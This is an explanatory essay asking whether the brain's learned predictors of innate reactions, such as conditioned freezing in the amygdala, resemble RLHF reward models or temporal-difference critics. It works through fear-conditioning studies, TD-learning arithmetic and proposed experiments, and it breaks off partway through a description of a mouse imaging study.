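# Are the brain's predictors of innate reactions reward models or critics?

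## What are the brain's predictors of innate reactions, and what are they compared with?

A rat that has heard a tone several times just before a shock to its feet will freeze when it next hears the tone, whether or not a shock follows. A circuit in its brain has learned that the tone comes before a shock, and now triggers a defence that previously required a real threat. Similar circuits make a dog salivate at the sight of its bowl and a patient's heart race in a dentist's waiting room. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared these circuits with parts of machine-learning systems, most often the reward model, which engineers fit to human judgments, and the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come.

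*Impairments in Fear Extinction Memory and Basolateral Amygdala Plasticity* describes a concrete version of the experiment, using a rat model of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers put each rat in a chamber with a metal-grid floor and observed how much it froze during the two minutes before any tone or shock. In each of the four trials that followed, a tone sounded for 20 seconds, and a current of 1 milliampere ran through the floor during the last two seconds. A rat counted as freezing when it held still, apart from breathing, for at least a second. The researchers measured learning by the share of time the rat spent freezing.

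In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral cue (the conditioned stimulus) precedes an event that matters to it by nature (the unconditioned stimulus). The response to the natural event is an innate reaction, which genetically specified circuits produce without learning. Innate reactions include freezing, flinching, salivating, a change of heart rate and a burst of pleasure at something sweet, and most are involuntary. *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals* describes an experiment by Kapp and colleagues in which rabbits heard a tone that predicted a shock near the eye and saw a light that did not. Within a few repetitions, their hearts slowed at the tone and barely changed at the light. Nobody had trained the rabbits to do anything, and rabbits cannot slow their hearts on purpose.

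### The circuits

Innate reactions come mostly from the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, a small region just above the brainstem. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI (last revised January 2026), the physicist turned AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls these two regions the "steering subsystem", which he estimates is less than a tenth of the human brain. He compares it to the dull part of a company's tax software that lists which form goes with which case. The steering subsystem has similar rules, such as raising goosebumps when cold, or contracting certain muscles and releasing certain hormones to vomit. On his account, the rest of the brain learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless early in life and become useful with experience.

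The periaqueductal gray, a column of cells in the midbrain, is the important part of the brainstem for freezing. Watson, Cerminara and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Correlates of Fear in the Periaqueductal Gray*, recorded from it in rats. They assign its upper part to a network that coordinates innate freezing and its lower part to another that coordinates freezing at a learned cue. So "predictor of an innate reaction" is a slight simplification. A rat freezes at a learned tone much as it would at a natural threat, but the command seems to travel by a partly separate route.

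The learned part of the route runs through the amygdala, a cluster of cell groups deep in each side of the brain. Signals for the tone arrive mainly in its lateral nucleus. For the animal to connect the tone with the shock, the signals for each have to meet, and most researchers think they do so in the amygdala, according to *Variations on the theme*, a review of the cerebellum's role in emotion. The lateral nucleus and the neighbouring basal nucleus are part of the basolateral amygdala, which stores the association. From there signals pass to the central nucleus. According to *Lesions of the posterior paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus attenuate fear expression*, the medial part of the central nucleus sends fibres down to the areas of the hypothalamus and brainstem that carry out freezing and the bodily changes that accompany it.

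Lesions support this map, since damage to either the basolateral or the central amygdala impairs the kind of conditioning the rabbits underwent. In Kapp's rabbits, the central amygdala also became more active in response to the tone but not the light. It is therefore fairly clear where the learning happens, but much less clear what rule the synapses follow. Sun, Gooch and Sah (2020), in *Fear conditioning and the basolateral amygdala*, call the evidence linking synaptic change in this region to fear learning strong, but say that no mechanism yet fully explains the learning. This gap leaves more room to argue about which algorithm the amygdala runs.

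The amygdala also handles more than threats. In the preprint *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) trained mice to associate odours with outcomes. Mice given stable pairings formed lasting estimates of the odours' value, and those estimates depended on synaptic change in the basolateral amygdala.

Another group of predictors is probably in the ventral striatum, the lower part of a large structure beneath the cortex. The ventral striatum includes the nucleus accumbens, which often comes up in accounts of pleasure and motivation. The striatum's main cells, called spiny neurons, have a lot of information to use in making predictions. *Models of basal ganglia* estimates that a single spiny neuron receives nearly 20,000 different inputs from the cortex.

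Dopamine neurons in the midbrain project to the striatum, and their firing made the comparison with critics famous. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* recounts experiments in which Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from these neurons in monkeys that received treats after a visual cue. Once a monkey had learned what the cue meant, the extra dopamine came at the cue and no longer at the treat. If the experimenters then withheld the treat, the neurons fired less than usual at about the time it should have come. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, then postdoctoral researchers at the Salk Institute, recognised that this pattern looked like the temporal-difference error, which computer scientists were already using to train critics.

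That resemblance concerns the teaching signal and does not establish which structure makes the predictions. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which the ventral striatum anticipates the rewards themselves, while the amygdala learns about the cues that go with them. The model is partly intended to explain findings that many researchers consider inconsistent with a simple prediction-error account of dopamine.

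### Why the prediction has to be learned

Byrnes's favourite illustration is a golfer who hears someone shout "Fore!" and gets hit in the face by a ball half a second later. After a few such accidents, the golfer flinches at the shout.

Evolution has built in reactions to some cues. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, often a diving bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Such a detector works from birth, which is a large advantage when the first mistake may be fatal. But it can respond only to cues that recurred over many generations, and golf is too recent for evolution to have built in a flinch.

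Byrnes describes another obstacle, which would apply even to some very old cues. On his account, the cortex learns patterns in its inputs from experience, so which neurons represent "tone" or "golf ball" depends on the history of the individual brain. The genome cannot specify a connection from the golf-ball neurons to the flinching circuit, because no neurons represent golf balls until the animal has had experience, and the location of those that eventually do varies from brain to brain.

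The genome can specify a teaching signal, though. The cells that respond to a blow on the face sit in much the same place in everyone, so development can connect them to a learning circuit. The same circuit receives many unsorted signals from the cortex, most of them irrelevant. When a blow lands, the circuit strengthens inputs that tended to be active a fraction of a second earlier. Inputs that keep firing without a blow following lose their influence. Eventually the shout is enough to trigger the output, and the person flinches before the ball arrives. Engineers call this supervised learning because each blow supplies a label, which is a target from outside the learner that shows what its output should have been. This works for any cue the cortex can represent, including the low ceiling of one particular cave.

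In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes names serious opponents of the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. They include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and, with some reservations about terminology, Jeff Hawkins among those who agree with him.

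Recent cell atlases of the mouse brain bear on the dispute. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review that has not yet passed peer review, Chen and Macosko (2026) observe that neuron types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, cerebellum and striatum have far less variety and mostly repeat the same types. We would expect this pattern if the deep regions held hundreds of special-purpose circuits and the others ran a few general learning algorithms at scale. It does not show that the cortex starts out blank, since neurons of a few standard types could still have useful connections between them from the start.

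The case for learned predictors needs only the much weaker premise that genes don't specify neurons for concepts such as golf. Nobody thinks they do, even if genes specify a good part of the cortex in advance.

### Reward models and critics in AI training

Both AI components belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward is a number. In a board game it is easy to define, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. A formula for how helpful an answer is would be much harder to write, so engineers fit one to people's judgments instead, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

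Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt. The team then trained a network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people had ranked higher. Next, the language model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The rankings are the labels in this procedure, and the reward model's output doesn't change them.

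A language model's answer may run to thousands of tokens (word fragments), some helpful and some harmful, but the score arrives only at the end. A critic addresses this by estimating, at each point in the answer, how much reward is still to come. When the estimate rises after a token, that token was probably a good choice, and training can reinforce it immediately.

Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, describes the same difficulty in animals. A monkey has to reach for food, pick it up and carry it to its mouth before tasting it, so some process has to credit the earlier movements. Barto's critic has a fixed part and an adaptive part. The fixed part assigns a number to what the animal senses at that moment, according to preferences set by evolution. The adaptive part learns to forecast the numbers still to come, and it learns partly from its own later forecasts. Engineers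 now usually reserve the word "critic" for the adaptive part. The fixed part supplies the reward, as a reward model does in chatbot training.

One training run can contain both a reward model and a critic. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic, and started that critic as a copy of the reward model. Critics have since become optional. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, which avoids training a second large network. DeepSeek used GRPO for its R1 reasoning models in 2025. One of them, R1-Zero, also had no learned reward model, because simple rules can check whether a mathematical answer is right.

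In 2025, researchers at ByteDance tried to repair the critic instead. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan et al.) traced PPO's failures on long chains of reasoning to the way it trains its critic. One fault it identified was starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to score fragments low because they are incomplete, whereas a critic must estimate how well a fragment will turn out. The paper's method, VC-PPO, trains the critic separately before the main run. Its successor, VAPO (Yue et al., 2025), scored about 60 on a competition mathematics test, more than ten points above the critic-free results it was compared with. This is one laboratory's comparison on one test, and it hardly shows that critics will soon return everywhere. It does suggest that reward models and critics are different enough that a copy of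 a reward model is a poor starting point for a critic.

### The question and three answers

Whether a circuit in the amygdala or ventral striatum that learns to predict an innate reaction is more like a reward model or a critic depends on its training signal. If it learns only from the innate reaction, as a reward model learns only from labellers' rankings, it is closer to a reward model. If it also learns from its own later predictions, it has the defining feature of a critic.

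Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI, takes the first view in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. He proposes that supervised learning trains a reward model on the rewards an animal has experienced and a separate predictor, mainly in the amygdala, on its upcoming brainstem reflexes. The actor-critic tradition that descends from *A model of how the basal ganglia generate and use neural signals* (Houk, Adams and Barto, 1995) places a critic in the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, with dopamine as its error signal. Byrnes proposes a hybrid in which hardwired circuits sometimes supply a true label and at other times send the learner's own prediction back to it as the target. Even a sympathetic essay in Asterisk describes his theory as "far from validated in its details".

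## How does a reward model differ from a critic?

A reward model and a critic both take in a description of a situation and output a single number, and engineers can build both from the same network. They differ in where the training target comes from, how much of the future the number covers, and how the rest of the system uses it. People often conflate these differences because a typical reward model and a typical critic differ in all three. But a brain circuit could resemble a reward model in one respect and a critic in another.

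### Where the training target comes from

Take the golfer's flinch again. Before the ball arrives, the learning circuit outputs a prediction, V, of how strong the flinch will be. Then the ball hits, hardwired circuits produce a flinch of strength y, and y serves as the label. A common measure of how wrong the prediction was is the squared error:

loss = (y − V)²

To reduce the loss, the learner moves V some fraction of the way towards y. That fraction is the learning rate, α:

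new V = V + α(y − V)

With a learning rate of 0.5, a prediction of 0.2 and a flinch of strength 1, the new prediction is 0.6. Barto gives a version of this rule for a simple artificial neuron. That version also multiplies the error by each input's activity at the time of the prediction, so the weights of silent inputs don't change.

Reward models for chatbots usually learn from comparisons instead. The standard method, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, borrows a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength p, and that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score s, the probability depends only on the gap between the scores:

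P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The reward model supplies the scores, and training adjusts it to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, that means reducing the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected)

When the two scores are equal, the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking supplied six to 36 comparisons.

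Adding 100 to every score would leave this loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. For innate reactions, zero means no reaction, and the brain doesn't have to infer a reaction's strength from comparisons. Squared error is therefore the better formula for a brain circuit that learns from such reactions. The analogy between the amygdala and a reward model rests on the label's outside origin, since nothing in a fear-conditioning experiment corresponds to a judge choosing between two answers.

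A critic has a harder target. It estimates the sum of all future rewards, with each one shrunk according to its delay:

V(now) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. A learner could in principle wait, add up the rewards and use the total as a label. Barto points out that to predict a signal k steps ahead, the learner has to store its last k predictions and the inputs behind them until the outcome arrives. A sum that never ends would require infinite storage and an infinite wait.

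The way out is to notice that everything after r₁ is γ times the same sum, started one step later. Correct predictions must therefore satisfy V(now) = r + γV(next), where r is the reward that arrives between the two moments. The amount by which a pair of predictions fails to satisfy this is the temporal-difference (TD) error, usually written δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The critic then changes its earlier prediction by α times δ. Its target, r + γV(next), is bootstrapped because it contains the critic's own later prediction.

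Barto explains that a critic can learn from its own later predictions, even though they are as wrong as the earlier ones at the start of training, because the target also includes r, real information that the earlier prediction lacked. He compares the process to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". Under fairly general conditions, the predictions converge to the correct values. Like a label learner, a critic also depends on outside signals. If nothing follows a reward, V(next) is zero and the target is r, so the critic learns its last prediction before the reward exactly as it would from a label.

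Bootstrapping can change what a learner concludes from the same experience. Suppose a rat hears a tone ten times. The first nine times, the tone comes alone, and a shock follows it on eight of them. The tenth time, a light comes on before the tone, and no shock follows. A learner fitted to outcomes gives the light a value of 0, because no shock followed the light the one time it appeared. A TD learner that goes over the same ten episodes until its predictions settle gives the tone a value of 0.8. Without discounting, it gives the light 0.8 too, because the light led to the tone.

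The TD answer is better if the light has no bearing on what the tone means, and worse if the light signals safety. TD learning relies on the assumption that the present situation contains everything relevant to what comes next, which the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* calls the Markov condition. If the light matters and the brain has lost track of it by the time the tone sounds, the bootstrapped answer will be wrong.

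### How far ahead the output looks

A typical reward model scores a finished answer, while a critic predicts future reward, and the discount factor, γ, determines how much of the future counts. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) interprets discounting as a chance that the future ends. Discounting by γ at every step gives the same expected total as not discounting but having a constant chance, 1 − γ, of ending at each step. With γ at 0.9, that chance is one in ten.

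How far ahead a critic predicts depends on the length of its steps as much as on its discount factor, γ. If steps last a tenth of a second and γ is 0.9, a reward one second away counts for about a third of its full value, and one two seconds away for about an eighth. In the fear-conditioning experiment with the rat model of Alzheimer's disease, the shock began 18 seconds after the tone did. A critic with steps of a tenth of a second would need a γ of about 0.996 to predict that shock at half strength when the tone began. So a circuit that appears to predict only the next instant might be a critic with a low γ, and a critic that predicts across many seconds needs either a very high γ or longer steps.

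Because a critic predicts future reward, its values also depend on how the animal behaves. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example based on a T-shaped maze. Five positions lie in a row, with a reward of 1 at the left end and 2 at the right, and γ is 0.5. The animal starts in the middle and receives the reward on its second move, so the reward is halved once. The middle position is therefore worth 1 if the animal always goes right and 0.5 if it always goes left. An accurate critic gives these different values even though the rewards haven't changed. A reward model that scored the food at each end would give 1 and 2 in both cases.

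This is why the standard theory defines a value only relative to a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. Barto notes that the prediction problem assumes a fixed policy, although the purpose of reinforcement learning is to change it. When behaviour improves, the critic's predictions go out of date and it has to learn new ones.

### What the rest of the system does with the output

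In chatbot training, the reward model's output is the reward. In the standard setup, a critic's output is an expectation that the system compares with what actually happens.

Barto's account makes the division of labour plain. Alongside the critic sits an actor, the component that chooses actions. The actor receives the TD error as its teaching signal, and that signal has two parts:

δ = r + [γV(next) − V(now)]

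The first part is the reward itself. The part in brackets is the change in the critic's expectations, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement.

Suppose a circuit outputs 0.8 at two successive moments while nothing happens. If the circuit is a reward model, its output is the reward, so the actor receives 0.8 each time and learns to stay where it is. If the circuit is a critic, its output is an expectation, and the actor learns from the TD error. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that error is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8, or −0.08, so staying put counts as slightly worse than expected. The TD error is also zero when an animal receives a reward of 1 that it fully expected, whereas a reward model that scores an answer 1 will score it 1 however often the answer is repeated.

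The circuits that trigger innate reactions fit neither use very well. When the amygdala's output makes a rat freeze, it acts as a command. That output may also contribute to a teaching signal elsewhere in the brain, but the freezing isn't evidence that it does. The amygdala's training target is therefore a better guide than the use of its output to whether it resembles a reward model or a critic. The use of the output is more informative for the ventral striatum, because the actor-critic account requires dopamine neurons to receive its prediction and subtract it.

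### Four moments before a reaction

To see how much the target matters, suppose four successive moments lead to an innate reaction of strength 1, and then the trial ends. Every prediction starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The reaction replaces the reward in the TD formula.

On trial 1, the TD learner's first three predictions stay at zero, because each is followed by another prediction of zero. The reaction arrives at the fourth moment, so the error there is 1 and the prediction rises to 0.5. On trial 2, the third moment is followed by a prediction of 0.5, so its target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its prediction moves halfway there, to 0.225. The second moment's prediction starts to change on trial 3 and the first moment's on trial 4.

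A supervised learner could receive its labels in two ways. The label might reach only the prediction made just before the reaction, perhaps because the circuit can connect only events that are within a fraction of a second of each other. Or the learner might record the whole trial and give all four moments the same label after the reaction.

| Learner | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
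|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD, after trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TD, after trial 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| TD, after trial 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| TD, after trial 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| TD, settled | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Label for the last moment only, after trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Label for the last moment only, settled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Label for every moment in hindsight, after trial 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
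| Label for every moment in hindsight, settled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After one trial, the TD learner and the learner with one label per trial are identical. They differ from the second trial on, when the TD learner's new prediction starts to train the prediction made a moment earlier. The learner with hindsight labels learns faster than both, but it needs a memory that spans the trial, and once trained it does not distinguish an imminent reaction from one four steps away.

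The table assumes that the learner can tell the four moments apart. If a steady tone fills all four and the circuit receives the same input throughout, learning at the fourth moment also raises the predictions at the first three. So even if an animal starts to freeze at the beginning of a long tone, its brain may not be bootstrapping.

### Designs that don't fit the simple contrast

A critic can learn without bootstrapping. It can wait until the trial is over, count back from the reaction and use the observed, discounted totals as targets, which in the example are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. After one trial each prediction is half its target, and with more trials the predictions settle at the same values that TD learning reaches. This learner is supervised, because every target is an observed quantity, but it is still a critic, because it predicts discounted future reward under current behaviour.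 Since both methods reach the same values, an experimenter can't tell from the final predictions whether a circuit bootstraps, and has to watch the learning or break the usual sequence of events.

There is also a continuous range between the two methods. Generalized advantage estimation blends TD errors from many steps, and PPO training uses it to get a steadier signal, according to the publisher Manning's summary of a chapter on training language models. A setting, λ, determines the blend. At λ = 0, each prediction is updated using only the next one. At λ = 1, the bootstrapped terms cancel, so the errors add up to the complete observed return minus the original prediction.

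The brain could get a similar blend from an eligibility trace, a fading local record of which inputs were recently active. Suppose the TD learner in the example has traces with λ = 0.8. When the reaction arrives on trial 1, the error of 1 now raises the predictions for all four moments, to about 0.19, 0.26, 0.36 and 0.5. That looks much more like hindsight labelling than like the slow backward spread in the table, although the learner still uses the TD error.

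Reward models also become more like critics when they score unfinished answers. An outcome reward model, used for tasks such as mathematics, predicts after each token whether the final answer will be correct. In the version Lambert presents, training copies the final label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, onto every token of the solution. This is the hindsight learner from the example. Suppose half of the training solutions that open with a certain step end in a correct answer. The label at that step is then 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the prediction with the lowest loss is 0.5. An undiscounted critic for the system that wrote those solutions would also estimate 0.5.

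Lambert still distinguishes the two. He says an outcome reward model learns whether each token is correct, while a value function learns the sum of rewards from that token onwards. This seems to overstate the difference when the reward model's labels all come from the final answer, because such a model can learn to predict only whether that answer will be correct. His other distinctions are more convincing. Engineers fit an outcome reward model to fixed labels before the main training run, whereas a critic keeps learning from the current system's behaviour. The training algorithm also subtracts the critic's output from the return.

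A process reward model is trained on labels that mark each reasoning step as correct or incorrect. Correct algebra in an approach that won't solve the problem should get a high score from a process reward model and a low one from a critic. Both models produce scores throughout the answer, so frequent output alone doesn't make something a critic.

At the other extreme, a critic with γ = 0 predicts only the reward at the next step. The bootstrapped term vanishes, the error becomes r − V(now), and Barto notes that the critic's learning rule is then the same as the supervised rule for predicting one step ahead. No experiment can therefore distinguish the two. If the golfer's shout comes half a second before the ball and the circuit's time step is half a second, learning to flinch at the shout is equally good evidence for both.

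Finally, a TD learner can predict signals other than reward. Sutton and colleagues define a general value function by four choices: a policy to predict for, a signal to add up, a rule for when to stop adding, and a final amount to add when stopping. An ordinary critic is the special case in which the signal is reward. They tested the idea on a robot called the Critterbot. One predictor estimated the time left before the robot reached an obstacle. Its signal was 1 at every step of about 30 milliseconds, and the sum stopped when the front infrared sensor passed a threshold.

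Another predictor estimated how long the spinning robot would take to stop. The researchers started the robot on carpet, then hung it in the air, then put it on a wooden floor, and the predictions adjusted after each change. They also ran thousands of predictors at once, in real time, on laptops. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) report in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that their earlier work had shown that thousands of such predictions were accurate on a mobile robot, though only for one policy at a time.

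If TD learning is applied to the strength of a flinch or the rate of salivation instead of reward, it yields a discounted forecast of future flinching or salivation. Showing that a part of the amygdala predicts a particular defence, and not reward in general, would therefore not show that it learns as a reward model does. It could still learn as a critic does, but by adding up that defensive reaction over time instead of reward.

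### What an experiment could reveal

The clearest test of bootstrapping is second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a new cue because it precedes a cue the animal has already learned, with no innate trigger present. A researcher might pair a tone with a shock until the tone has a value of 1, and then show a light before the tone while leaving out the shock. For a TD learner with the settings used above, the first of these trials produces an error of 0.9 at the light and raises the light's value to 0.45. Meanwhile, the tone loses value because the shock no longer follows it. The light's value stays at 0.45 on the second trial and falls on the third. If the predictor is a critic, the response to the light should appear quickly and then fade.

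A learner whose labels come only from shocks would learn nothing about the light. But if the label is the animal's freezing, whatever caused it, then freezing at the tone supplies a label for the light, and second-order conditioning can occur without bootstrapping. An animal might also remember that the light leads to the tone and the tone to a shock, and work out the danger when it sees the light. Second-order conditioning is therefore evidence for a critic only to the extent that the experiment rules out these two explanations.

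Recordings of the teaching signal offer another test, because the TD error moves earlier over trials, while a supervised learner's error occurs when the label arrives and shrinks there as the prediction improves. In the four-moment example, the TD error is largest at the reaction on the first two trials. On trials 3 and 4 it is largest on the step from the third moment to the fourth, and by trial 7 on the step from the first to the second. If the first moment is a tone that comes without warning, the error eventually settles at the tone's arrival, since nothing earlier can predict it.

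With eligibility traces, a TD learner's error may not shift backward gradually. When λ is 1, the learner's second trial has one error at the tone and another at the reaction, with none in between. A gradual shift would therefore be strong evidence for a critic, but its absence would be only weak evidence against one. An error at the tone is still informative, because a pure label learner would not be expected to produce a teaching signal before its label arrives.

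Delay and repetition can help show how far ahead the circuit predicts. A critic's prediction should be weaker when the event is further off, as with the 0.729 at the first moment in the example, while a learner trained on hindsight labels makes the same prediction at every distance. The test is weak in both directions, because a critic with γ close to 1 shows hardly any decline, and a supervised learner can show one if animals are less sure of the timing over longer delays.

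Repeated events distinguish the two designs more clearly. If three reactions of strength 1 follow one another at successive steps, a critic just before the first should predict 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. A circuit that predicts only the strength of the coming reaction should stay at 1. Freezing is a poor measure here, because a rat that already freezes for the whole tone can't show a stronger prediction by freezing more. Using drops of juice and recording directly from the neurons would leave more room for the measured response to increase with the sum.

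The last prediction is that a critic's forecasts should change with the animal's own policy. In the row of five positions, an animal that switches from always going right to always going left should come to give the middle position half its former value, though the food at each end is the same. Likewise, if a rat learns to prevent the shock by pressing a lever when it hears the tone, a critic's forecast of shock at the tone should fall as the rat gets better at it. The forecast of a supervised learner fitted to the shocks that arrive would also fall, so this result would distinguish a forecast from a fixed score but wouldn't show whether the forecast bootstraps. A forecast that didn't track behaviour could still come from TD learning. Sutton and colleagues' robot spun at random for 100,000 steps, and from that experience eight TD learners each learned about a different policy that the robot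 was not following.

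## What teaches the amygdala: innate reactions or its own later predictions?

The amygdala learns as a critic does if its teaching signal can come from learned cues as well as from shocks and other innate triggers. Researchers have recorded, blocked and imitated this signal, mostly in rats and mice.

### The routes from shock to amygdala

The periaqueductal gray, the midbrain column that coordinates freezing, also sends signals upwards. Kincheski, Mota-Ortiz and colleagues (2012), in *The Dorsolateral Periaqueductal Gray and Its Role in Mediating Fear Learning*, taught rats to fear the smell of amyl acetate without any shock. They paired the smell with an injection of a neuron-exciting chemical into the column's dorsolateral part. So stimulating a defence circuit directly can replace the shock, as we would expect if labels come from the hardwired machinery behind innate reactions.

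*Functional organization of the midbrain periaqueductal gray for regulating aversive memory formation* adds that normal learning requires activity in the dorsolateral part, but not the ventrolateral part, during an aversive experience. This matches Watson and colleagues' division, in which the upper part serves innate freezing and the lower part serves freezing at learned cues. The route from the periaqueductal gray to the lateral amygdala is uncertain. There is no direct connection, and although the relevant neurons project to the thalamus, they also branch to other parts of the brainstem.

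Pain signals also travel through the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem region that connects directly to the central amygdala. *The parabrachial-to-amygdala pathway provides aversive information to induce avoidance behavior in mice* contrasts this connection with the better-known route from the spinal cord through the thalamus, which passes through the lateral or basolateral amygdala before reaching the central amygdala. In *The lateral parabrachial nucleus is actively involved in the acquisition of fear*, Sato, Ito and colleagues (2015) manipulated the parabrachial nucleus in mice and concluded that it takes part in fear learning.

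Innate threats other than pain can also start the signal. Kang and colleagues (2022) identified two groups of neurons, one in the thalamus and one in the brainstem, that respond to innate threat cues from several senses. They pass the signal to the lateral and central amygdala in parallel. Because the signal has several routes, if blocking one weakens learning, that shows only that the route contributes.

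### Why an expected shock teaches less

In *Neural substrates for expectation-modulated fear learning in the amygdala and periaqueductal gray*, Johansen, Tarpley and colleagues (2010) recorded from both regions while rats learned to fear a cue paired with a shock. Neurons in both regions responded less to the shock when the rats expected it. When the researchers silenced the periaqueductal gray with a drug, the amygdala's responses to the shock weakened and the rats learned less.

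A response that shrinks with expectation looks like a temporal-difference error, and dopamine neurons are famous for something similar. But a supervised learner's error shrinks in the same way. Suppose the shock has strength 1 and the prediction just before it is 0.8. The supervised error is

y − V = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

and the TD error, with a discount factor of 0.9 and nothing to predict after the shock, is

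r + γV(next) − V(now) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = 0.2

Measuring the response to the shock, however precisely, can't show whether the amygdala learns from innate reactions or from its own later predictions. Either kind of prediction error also explains why an animal that already expects a shock after a tone learns little about a light that starts to accompany the tone. *Placing prediction into the fear circuit* (McNally, Johansen and Blair, 2011) links the periaqueductal gray to prediction error in associative and computational models of learning, and the link holds for both reward models and critics.

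The subtraction has a plausible mechanism. *A feedback neural circuit for calibrating aversive memory strength* (Ozawa et al., 2017) found that a cue that predicts a shock activates a pathway from the central amygdala to pain-suppressing neurons in the periaqueductal gray. According to *Midbrain somatostatin-expressing cells control pain-suppression during defensive states*, the periaqueductal gray acts on the spinal cord mainly through a relay in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. A learned prediction can therefore weaken the pain signal near its source.

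When Ozawa and colleagues switched off the pathway with light, neurons in the lateral amygdala again responded strongly to shocks the rats expected, and the level of learned fear reset. Normally the feedback blocks further learning once the animal expects the shock, according to Neuroscience News' *The Power of Expectation Can Restrain Hyper-Emotional Memories in the Brain*. Joshua Johansen, who led the work, says in the article that feedback so early in the pain pathway lets the nervous system send the same prediction error to many brain areas.

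On this account, the amygdala receives the difference y − V already computed. An engineer would instead give the learner a fixed label y and do the subtraction inside it, but the arithmetic is the same. The reward model's formula and the critic's both subtract V(now), so finding the circuit that does this doesn't favour either one. They differ in γV(next), which only the critic's formula includes and which shows up only when a learned cue teaches the animal about something that came before it.

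### Cells that respond to both shock and cue

Experiments on mice have complicated the usual picture, in which the lateral amygdala learns and the central amygdala sends out commands. The central amygdala contains a large group of neurons that make an enzyme called PKC-δ. The review *Molecular diversity and functional dynamics in the central amygdala* describes these neurons as encoding prediction errors and possibly sending a teaching signal back to the basolateral amygdala.

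There is strong evidence that these cells help teach the amygdala. In 11 mice, a toxin kept the cells from releasing their transmitter, and the mice froze far less at the learned tone than 11 controls. In brain slices, conditioning had not strengthened the synapses in the lateral amygdala as it normally does. When only one side of the brain received the toxin, the synapses failed to strengthen on that side but strengthened normally on the other, so a general loss of alertness can't be the reason. Using light to silence the cells only during the shock also impaired the memory.

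In a further experiment, blocking the PKC-δ cells with a drug reduced how strongly 24 lateral amygdala neurons in four mice responded to shock. The cells' signal seems to reach these neurons through other regions, and midbrain dopamine neurons are one candidate for the relay.

It is more doubtful whether the cells as a group encode a prediction error. In recordings from three mice, 93 of 190 PKC-δ cells responded to an aversive event, and 39 of those 93 responded significantly less as training went on. But when some of the events came without warning, only 21.1% of the responsive cells reacted more strongly to the surprise, while 8.8% reacted less strongly and most showed no clear difference.

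The same recordings are weak evidence for a critic. The share of cells that responded to the cue rose from 10.2% before training to 20.0% during training and 26.5% in a later test. We wouldn't expect cells that only relayed labels to respond to the cue. If the recorded cells' activity at the cue changed synapses in the lateral amygdala, as their activity at the shock does, a learned cue could teach the amygdala about an earlier cue. However, nobody tested this in these mice, and the cells may only have been passing learned fear on towards the body.

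### A label made of many neurons

Grewe, Gründemann and colleagues (2017) give the most detailed view of what changes in the basolateral amygdala in *Neural ensemble dynamics underlying a long-term associative memory*. They mounted tiny microscopes on the heads of 12 mice and tracked 3,655 neurons over six days, using a protein that glows when a cell is active. On the third day, they paired one tone with a foot shock five times. A second tone never came with a shock.

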